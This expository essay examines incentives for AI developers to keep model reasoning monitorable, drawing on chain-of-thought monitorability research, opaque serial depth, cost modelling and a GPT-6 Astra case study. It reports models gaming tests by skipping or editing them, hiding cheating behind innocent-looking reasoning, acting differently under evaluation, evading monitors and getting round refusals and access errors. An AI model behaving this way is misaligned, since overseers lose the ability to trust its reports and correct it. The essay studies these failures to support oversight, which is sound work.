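# Regulatory and market incentives for AI developers to build systems that are easier to align

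## What makes one AI system easier to align than another

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend, and being able to check that it does. How hard this is depends partly on what the system can do and partly on how its developer built it. Two equally capable language models can differ in whether they reason in English or in rows of numbers that nobody can read, how long they act without checking with anyone, and whether outsiders can inspect their internals. *Ease of alignment* means how little effort and risk it takes to align a system of a given capability, insofar as that depends on its design. The definition holds capability fixed because a weak chatbot is easy to align whatever its design.

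Developers make these design choices under commercial pressure over speed, price and performance. Courts, insurers, regulators and large customers can also influence these choices.

### Test results, safeguards and design

People who call an AI system safe may mean that it behaved well in tests, that its developer put safeguards around it, or that its design lets people steer and check it. Spending money on one of these may not improve the others.

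Developers test a model by putting it in staged situations and recording what it does. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise a test may look harmless during the test and act differently after release. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's interviews with 25 experts, reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A clean test record is still evidence, but only about behaviour under test conditions, and it gets weaker as models improve.

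Safeguards are added around a finished model. They include filters that refuse certain requests, a second model that reads the outputs, and software that blocks and rolls back suspicious actions. They can work well, but they can only use what the model exposes. For example, a monitor can't read a model's reasoning if that reasoning never becomes text.

An AI system's design determines what people can inspect and where they can intervene. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" to mean the inherent characteristics and design features that make an audit possible, such as traceable decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers must be able to intervene as well as watch. A company that adds a filter to a finished model spends money on safety without making the model easier to align.

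### How a transformer writes, and why people can read its reasoning

A model's architecture is the structure of its computation, which the developer fixes before or during training. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, and a transformer writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time:

1. Software cuts the text so far into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a further step then transforms the numbers at each position separately.
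3. From the numbers at the top of the stack, the model computes a probability for every token it knows.
4. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and goes back to step 1.

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It can get from an upper layer back to a lower one only through the token the model has just written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by the researcher Tomek Korbak, calls this a serendipitous feature of transformers. A single pass can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence.

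Some problems need more steps in sequence than that. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the toy example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, whose product is 25, and then 3 and 7, which fit. Each line it writes becomes input for the next pass, so the text, called the model's *chain of thought* (CoT), serves as working memory. A strong model may well solve this example in one pass, but no fixed stack of layers can solve every problem that way. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites results in complexity theory showing that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow computations cannot solve some problems that longer ones solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning.

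None of this guarantees that people can understand the text, but they usually can, because a model first learns to predict human writing and so tends to use words roughly as people do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can follow it. On easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning from habit, which helps a monitor but gives much weaker assurance.

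*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, and especially whether it will cause harm, from its reasoning, actions or internals. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads the model's reasoning and flags problems. When models have cheated on a task or sabotaged data, their reasoning has often included explicit statements of this, such as "Let's hack".

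The record has gaps, though. In a thought experiment from Bar-Ilan University, retold in TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, a person solving a problem at a blackboard loses all memory every ten seconds and may leave one word behind each time. The words help the person towards the solution but don't preserve the thinking in between. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Exame also describes a UK AISI simulation in which a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. This shows that a plausible explanation can mislead a monitor, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens,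 because OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor a reason, and the monitor came from the same model family as the system it watched.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

*Latent reasoning*, which researchers also call neuralese, is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it down. The standard example is Meta's experimental method COCONUT, in which the model skips step 4 above and repeatedly feeds its final internal state back into the first layer before it writes anything. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that English limits how much information a model can carry from one step of its reasoning to the next. A model that uses latent reasoning might therefore become more capable but much harder to monitor.

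A *looped transformer* is a smaller departure. It passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. According to Raschka, the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications per token. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Both models save memory by storing each layer's weights once, and both can still write a chain of thought in ordinary words.

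Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also hide content from overseers when they work together. They mostly exchange text at present, but Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes the alternative, latent communication. In this approach, agents share memories stored as internal numbers or pass each other parts of their cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens. Each agent might then write readable notes while sending the important content in a form that overseers can't read directly.

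### Measuring how much can stay hidden

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a measure that covers all these cases. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computing steps that a model can take without passing through readable text. They count elementary operations instead of layers, because engineers disagree about what a layer is. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

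$$D \approx L\,(4w + s + 17)$$

Here $D$ is the depth and $L$ is the number of layers. The formula depends on the model's width $d$ (how many numbers represent each token) and the text's length $S$ in tokens only through $w$ and $s$, their base-2 logarithms rounded up. The logarithms arise because adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds.

For a model with a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. A model that runs 64 layers once has a depth of 64 × 82 = 5,248, and so does a model that runs 32 layers twice. The looped model stores about half as many layer weights but has no more room for hidden sequential reasoning. If the 32-layer model instead fed its final state back to itself for 1,000 steps without writing any text, its depth would be 2,624,000. For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model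 reasoning in text with a depth above 17,000.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | one pass: $L(\log S + \log d)$ |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | $(L + S)\log d$ |
| Looped transformer | depth of one loop × number of loops |
| Latent chain of thought | depth of one pass × number of latent steps |
| Memory stored as internal numbers | no limit from $L$, $S$ or $d$ |

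So knowing that a model is looped isn't enough to tell how opaque it is. Raschka goes further and doubts that looping contributes much to hidden reasoning at all. He has a point for two passes through a modest stack, but the number of passes can be much higher. He describes one research model with two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers, whose operator can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. With the same weights, that model applies 36 layers per token at the lowest setting and 260 at the highest. Sheffield and colleagues note that even a doubling of depth equals years of ordinary growth in text-reasoning models. They also describe a looped variant that shares its cache between passes, so its depth rises with every token it writes. This is why reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping didn't establish how opaque it is.

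The measure depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of tokens at once and refines it in up to 48 steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts and the numbers that accompany them count as readable. If they don't, its depth is roughly 48 times greater in the worst case, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. Sheffield and colleagues put DiffusionGemma in the high-depth group because its initial training did not tie those accompanying numbers to anything people can read. They also expect tools for decoding internal numbers to become less effective as models grow.

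Monitorability can also fall with little or no increase in depth. Training can turn a chain of thought into gibberish without adding a step, and agents that share parts of their caches may gain a private channel while adding little depth. Depth is best read as a measure of how much hidden reasoning a design *permits*.

### The 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability

The paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues has shaped most of this debate. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AISI, who signed as individuals, not for their employers. The paper claims only that readable reasoning offers an unusual chance to catch an intention to misbehave, that monitoring it is imperfect like every other method of oversight, and that the chance may not last.

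They described several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct final answers, not for legible reasoning, so more of it may let the text drift away from English. Developers may also train the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite, and it may then reflect the model's actual decision process less faithfully. Training the answer to please people can also alter the reasoning, because the same weights often produce both. Finally, a new architecture may let a model reason without writing anything down.

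Evidence since then suggests that architecture is only part of the problem. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two warning signs. One is no-CoT capability, or what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The other is CoT controllability, or how far a model can change its written reasoning on instruction, which would help it mislead a monitor. Better text prediction in initial training raised no-CoT capability, as did some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. If they are right, some monitorability will be lost even if no developer chooses an opaque design, and incentives aimed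 only at architecture will not prevent that loss.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The result is encouraging, but these were laboratory models, so it doesn't show that the method would work on frontier models.

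The position paper recommended that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release) and use the scores when they decide what to train and release. A developer might reconsider an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, or go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. The paper also accepted that a small loss of monitorability could be worth it if direct training of the reasoning greatly improved alignment.

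The paper makes no recommendation on whether a company should show the chain of thought to users. Doing so would let more people spot problems, but it would also give the company a legal and reputational reason to train the reasoning until it *looked* safe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, raises the same concern and does not recommend public disclosure. An incentive to disclose the chain of thought could therefore make a system harder to align.

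### Other design choices, and why readable reasoning has the best evidence

Developers also choose how much autonomy to give a system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who face long streams of intermediate actions that agents produce faster than the users can meaningfully review. An agent that stops for approval before it deletes files or moves money is easier to steer than one that only reports these actions afterwards, regardless of what either writes in its chain of thought.

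Memory matters for a similar reason. *Loss of Oversight*, the full UK AISI report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), notes that current systems store memories as text, but future ones may store them as numbers or keep changing their own weights between sessions. Developers can also decide how much access overseers get to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. Commercial systems have begun to use simple detectors that read activations, but according to Taylor and colleagues, more advanced methods are still too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

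The same report rates the chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal available today. Researchers have also tested it more directly than the alternatives and can trace its loss to specific decisions about architecture and training, so it is the best place to look for the effects of incentives. But a readable chain of thought is only one of the properties that make a system easier to align. A model can reason in clear English towards an aim its users would hate, and reading about the aim doesn't correct it. Experts disagree about how much would be lost without a readable chain of thought. Some experts interviewed by the UK AISI think that monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones could be enough to prevent harm. If so, a developer gives up less by choosing an opaque design than the position paper implies.

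### When an incentive counts

An incentive is anything that changes what a decision is worth to whoever makes it, such as a sale, a fine, an insurance premium or the loss of a key employee. It affects how easy a system is to align only if it would lead a developer to design the system differently. A rule requiring a company to report accidents within three days may do a lot of good, but it doesn't change the design if the company responds by hiring a reporting team and building the same model. A customer who refuses to buy any system without readable records of its reasoning might lead the developer to change the design.

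A design that makes a system easier to align doesn't by itself show that incentives worked, because developers may have chosen it for other reasons. They adopted chains of thought largely because writing out the steps makes models more capable, and the safety benefit was a side effect. Today's readable models are therefore poor evidence that anyone rewards readability. Better evidence would come from cases where a developer turns down an opaque design that is faster or cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum asks its industry to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, "all else equal", but incentives are needed only when the alternative has an advantage. Companies make these decisions internally, where outsiders can't easily see them. The position paper suggests that developers record in the system card why they went ahead with an unmonitorable architecture, which would reveal some of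 their reasoning, but only for models that are released to the public. To learn about designs that a company abandoned before release, outsiders have to rely on staff accounts or compare what developers built before and after a law, contract or lawsuit.

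## What a readable design costs, and who benefits from it

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable enough to monitor may end up with a slower, weaker or more expensive product. Researchers call this loss the *monitorability tax*. The developer bears all of it, but much of the benefit goes to people whom a badly monitored model might have harmed. Economists call this kind of effect an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who made the decision.

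### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can build its next model in two ways. The opaque design saves $200 million a year in computing, after subtracting what the developer loses because its engineers can no longer read the model's reasoning. The readable design lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 1.5% to 1%, which avoids $250 million a year in expected losses. The developer would bear only 10% of such losses, through compensation and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest.

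| Who is counting | Yearly cost of the readable design | Expected losses avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, including the developer | $200m | $250m | gain of $50m |
| The developer alone | $200m | $25m | loss of $175m |

A developer that looks only at its own accounts builds the opaque model, and society is $50 million a year worse off. More generally, it chooses the readable design when

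$$s \cdot \Delta p \cdot H + I \ge c$$

where $c$ is the yearly monitorability tax, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of an accident, $H$ is the harm, and $s$ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. $I$ is any further reward for choosing the readable design, or penalty for choosing the opaque one. If $s$ stays at 10%, $I$ has to be at least $175 million a year. If there is no other incentive, $s$ has to be at least 200/250, or 80%. A subsidy that the developer would receive with either design adds nothing to $I$.

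Outside incentives are useful only if the tax is between $25 million and $250 million. If it were $20 million, the developer would choose the readable design anyway, and if it were $300 million, the design would cost society more than it saved. Nobody knows the real chance of a large accident, but researchers have begun to measure what readability costs.

### The cost of leaving the reasoning alone

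One form of the tax comes from training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to watch a frontier model as it trained on coding tasks. The frontier model earned its reward by making a set of automated tests pass. It discovered that on nearly every task it could get the reward by quitting the program before all the tests had run, or by raising an error that made the software skip them. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers score it.

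A monitor given only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of these cases, while one also given the chain of thought caught 95%. The two known tricks accounted for 81% of the first monitor's alarms and 77% of the second's, though some of the other alarms may have caught different cheating.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward for a less capable model, which they allowed to edit the tests it was supposed to pass. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed after they reversed the edits. Early in training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than a model trained without the monitor. With further training, however, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat.

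Keeping the monitor out of the reward therefore means giving up a real improvement. This is hard to do voluntarily, because the early gains from including the monitor show up in test scores, while the later damage is hard to detect. The experiment is old and used a non-frontier model, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how much a developer would lose today.

A developer can also accidentally train a model in ways that could make its reasoning less readable. OpenAI later found that it had unintentionally graded the chain of thought during some training runs, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) accepts most of that argument and says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.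 Even a company that wants readable reasoning has to put engineering effort into preventing its graders from scoring that reasoning.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The nearest thing to a published price comes from experiments that OpenAI released in December 2025. To compare models, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), first needed a score that wouldn't change merely because one model misbehaved more often than another. They used

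$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property of interest that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% scores 0.76.

Their suite has 13 evaluations. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In others, the model solves a maths problem with only a few possible routes to the answer, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of them. The suite also includes impossible coding tasks, where any model that passes the tests must have cheated.

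OpenAI studied the effect of model size on monitorability by training a family of models whose initial training differed in computing by a factor of about 100, according to the company's own account, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The team then gave every model reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared monitorability between models that performed equally well.

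A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This makes sense because a larger transformer does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything, while a small model has to do more of it in the text.

A readable design requires extra computing. Spending that computing on longer reasoning by the large model instead would give slightly better answers but lower monitorability. OpenAI calls the readable design's loss of capability small and suggests that developers may have to accept it in high-stakes uses.

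The result has some weak points. The team trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. They tested capability on subjects close to those in the training data, so the trade-off might be different for other subjects. They also left out waiting time, a serious omission for anyone estimating the commercial cost, because a customer may not care how many chips produced an answer but will notice if it takes twice as long.

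Still, the experiment shows that a developer can make a model easier to monitor without inventing a new architecture, by spending more compute on reasoning. Guan and colleagues point out that reasoning effort is currently set at deployment. They found that monitorability was generally quite low when a monitor saw only actions or short chains of thought, and much higher at medium and high effort.

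The researchers also tried a cheaper method. They asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning the model wrote before replying. The developer pays only to follow up on the answers it chooses to question. This method helped most when the original reasoning was short. It worked less well when the monitor saw the reply without the reasoning behind it, so the developer still needs that reasoning to be readable.

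### What looping saves

The saving from looped transformers is easier to quantify. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay on the reported design of GPT-6 Astra, quotes a speculative calculation based on an earlier result. In that result, running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. The person who made the calculation expected a multiplier between 1.3 and 1.7, which would mean storing 23% to 41% fewer parameters for the same performance.

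But storing fewer parameters doesn't always reduce computing. If the developer ran the whole 7.25-trillion-parameter model twice, each token would take roughly as much computing as one pass through 14.5 trillion parameters, or 45% more than the ordinary model needs. If only a fraction $f$ of the layers runs a second time, computing rises by a factor of about $1 + f$, so with a multiplier of 1.38 the developer uses less computing than the ordinary model only when $f$ is below 0.38.

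A commenter on the essay describes a more direct gain in Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters. By this account, it runs about 30% faster than an unlooped model that applies the same number of layers, because the chips spend less time fetching parameters from memory. A developer could then serve the same number of tokens with about 23% less hardware. The saving would reach the $200 million in the worked example only if the developer spent about $870 million a year on serving its model.

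These results don't support a saving of 50 to 90% in computing, which would put developers under far more pressure to loop. Even counting stored parameters, savings of 50% and 90% would require multipliers of 2 and 10, both well outside the range above. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), the report that made Astra's design public, credits the technique with improving the model's performance, which doesn't imply that the model is cheaper to run.

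More loops don't seem to bring proportionally larger gains either. Claude Fable, an AI model, wrote the essay's literature summary, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers, so the details deserve some caution. According to the summary, Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. Later and larger models used fewer loops, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie. In one set of small-scale experiments, ordinary looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a stabilised version trained with up to 12. Researchers had also long found that a model with more parameters beats one with more loops when both use the same amount of computing. Loopie's developers say their design overcomes this disadvantage, but it uses only two loops.

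If this pattern holds for frontier models, efficiency and readability conflict less than the news about looping suggests. A looped model has no more opaque serial depth than an ordinary model that applies the same number of layers, so Loopie's faster memory use doesn't make it less readable than that ordinary model. The developer incurs a monitorability tax only if it forgoes additional loops that would have made the model better.

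Developers may be tempted to add those loops later, though. A deeper ordinary model is slower and more expensive to train, and its depth is fixed afterwards. With a looped model, a developer might train cheaply at a low loop count and then raise it. Huginn rarely ran 64 loops in training, yet it could use them afterwards. Other looped models became unpredictable beyond the number of loops they had trained with, so a given design may not allow this.

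None of this shows how much performance developers lose by giving up fully latent reasoning. Nobody can measure that until someone builds a latent-reasoning model that outperforms the best models that reason in text.

### What the developer gains from each design

The most obvious benefit of opacity to a developer is lower running costs. Baker and colleagues note that tokens are expensive, and that a developer can make a model cheaper and faster by shortening its reasoning or using an architecture that does more computing per token. A developer that doesn't depend on monitoring the reasoning is also freer to train it, for example to comply with usage policies so that customers can be shown the text.

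Readability also has private benefits, some of them considerable. During the frontier training run that GPT-4o monitored, OpenAI's engineers used the alarms to find and fix faults in the training tasks. The monitor flagged the test-skipping trick before the staff noticed it. It also caught rarer tricks, including copying the expected answers out of test files and replacing a software library with a fake version. A developer that misses these cases rewards its model for faking results, and customers may then receive a coding assistant that fakes results in their work too.

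Readable reasoning also helps developers notice when their own tests are misleading. In a November 2026 study reported by Exame, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding tool. If the models had reasoned without text, OpenAI would have found the difference harder to notice.

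These benefits reduce the tax. If better debugging made the readable design worth another $60 million a year to the developer in the example, its net saving from opacity would fall to $140 million, and it would need to bear 56% of accident losses instead of 80%. But debugging mainly gives a developer a reason to catch frequent, clumsy cheating, which costs it money every week. A model that hides a rare and dangerous plan is a harder problem, and most of the harm would fall on other people. A company could therefore reasonably pay for enough readability to fix its training tasks, but much less than public safety requires.

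### Hidden from users, or unreadable to everyone

Distillation gives developers a separate reason to protect their models' reasoning. In distillation, one company trains a model on the outputs of another's, and detailed reasoning is useful material because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it had strengthened protections against unauthorised distillation of those two models.

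Fear of distillation gives developers a good reason to hide a model's reasoning but little reason to choose an opaque architecture, because they can let the model reason in ordinary text and not show that text to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's first reasoning models worked this way, using hidden reasoning tokens that Willison (2024) describes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model, so that the developer can leave the original reasoning unrestricted and still monitor it. Latent reasoning would give some extra protection against leaks, but the developer could no longer read the reasoning. No public evidence shows that fear of distillation has led a developer to choose an opaque architecture.

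Secrecy reduces how much outsiders gain from a readable design. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AISI, which ran the monitoring simulation described earlier, to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

### Would monitorability fall anyway?

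The study that Pachocki and colleagues published on 10 November 2026 is the main evidence for a serious objection to incentives aimed at architecture: monitorability may fall as models become more capable, whatever their design. Inc. Russia, a business news site, says that the study followed models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers tied gains in no-CoT capability to better *base models*. A base model is what a developer has after initial training on large amounts of text, before it uses reinforcement learning. The usual measure of its quality is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Researchers often report its logarithm:

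$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i)$$

Here $p(\text{token}_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and $N$ is the number of tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the company's recent models below 0.8. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so makes their models more intelligent, so they are unlikely to accept higher perplexity to make monitoring easier.

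The timing fits this explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) observes that OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. In December 2025, before the sharp improvement, OpenAI reported that it had examined two large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability. After the base models improved, it reported that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. But OpenAI also changed architectures and training methods over the same period, so the timing can't show which change was responsible. Perplexity scores also depend on how the text is split into tokens and on the choice of test text.

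Findings on CoT controllability have also shifted. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones, and models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on maths cut one small model's compliance rate by more than a factor of ten.

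By November the company warned that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can *increase* controllability. Both findings may be right, since the March trend came from a single small model and the effect could depend on what the training rewards. Either way, the March result was a poor guide to frontier models. Inc. Russia also reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so higher controllability is a warning sign but doesn't show that monitoring has already failed.

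The objection is right that a rule against looping would do nothing about better base models, but architecture can add to their effect. The essay on Astra cites research in which a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete without writing its reasoning. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would make the time horizon about six times as long. The essay's author, who worked on the research, isn't very confident in the figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. The essay also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test. If these figures are right, adding one loop is a modest concern, but adding several dozen could be a large one.

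The experiments with small and large models also show that developers still have choices about how to build a model at a given level of capability. An incentive tied to measured monitorability would influence more of those choices than a list of forbidden architectures. A developer could respond by using a smaller base model, paying for longer reasoning, changing its training data or limiting the number of loops. It could also train for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar do this without using a monitor in the reward, which avoids the problem that Baker and colleagues encountered. Their method repaired damaged models, and it also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

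The objection is more serious for the assumed benefit of a readable architecture. If better base models make written reasoning less informative, the readable design in the example might lower the yearly chance of an accident by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5. The expected losses avoided would fall to $150 million, while the design would still cost $200 million. Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would then choose the opaque model, and on those figures it would be right to do so.

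## The GPT-6 Astra case

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a public dispute over a choice much like the one in the worked example. It was about to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, when a news report claimed that the company had improved the model with a technique that lets it reason more without writing anything down. OpenAI has confirmed only parts of the story.

### From the leak to the launch

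According to Hashim, The Information reported on 1 September that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that the outlet compared the design to Huginn's. In such a model, hidden reasoning can't build up from token to token as it could in a recurrent network. The outlet also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

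That last detail did little to calm people. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety to date. On the same day, OpenAI published a blog post promising "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for Astra. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* calls this promise vague.

A few hours after the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the "depth of the computation graph" of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Depth here means the number of sequential steps a model takes before it writes a token. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Three colleagues made similar statements. Two of them,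 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were lead authors on the 2025 position paper, and OpenAI dismissed both about a month later.

Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its looping. That would confirm that Astra loops, but the passages Kahn and others quote from Pachocki's post don't mention looping. Later accounts present the architecture as fact, although the public evidence for it is still one anonymous source and a reply that didn't contradict that source.

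OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, and the launch produced headlines such as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's own *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents the fall in monitorability as one of the main safety facts about the launch.

### How Astra compares with its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the detailed results and mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI ran the monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues had designed. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol, and so did a monitor that also saw the model's actions.

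Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes nearly empty. When Astra wrote at length, the gap mostly disappeared. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, where something the researchers had added to the task shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the addition. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes only part of this improvement to clearer answers.

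Comparing the models at equal lengths makes Astra look somewhat better than it is in practice, because users choose a level of reasoning effort, not a number of tokens. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than Sol, and OpenAI found the difference in monitorability especially stark at that setting.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI repeated its tests of CoT controllability, comparing chains of thought of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The UK AISI ran its own version of the test and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

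The institute also tested the models on competition mathematics without a chain of thought. Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's result may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. However, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test that also favored Astra, which had 8.6 times better odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought than the next best model, Fable 5.1.

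The UK AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, though it was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases of unclear meaning. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, although OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text.

Most of OpenAI's tests of *behaviour* went in Astra's favour. In the table, higher figures in the first two rows mean a model may be harder to monitor, and higher figures in the other rows mean it misbehaved more.

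| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its own reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Maths time horizon with no written reasoning | 3.6 min | 30.9 min |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
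| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

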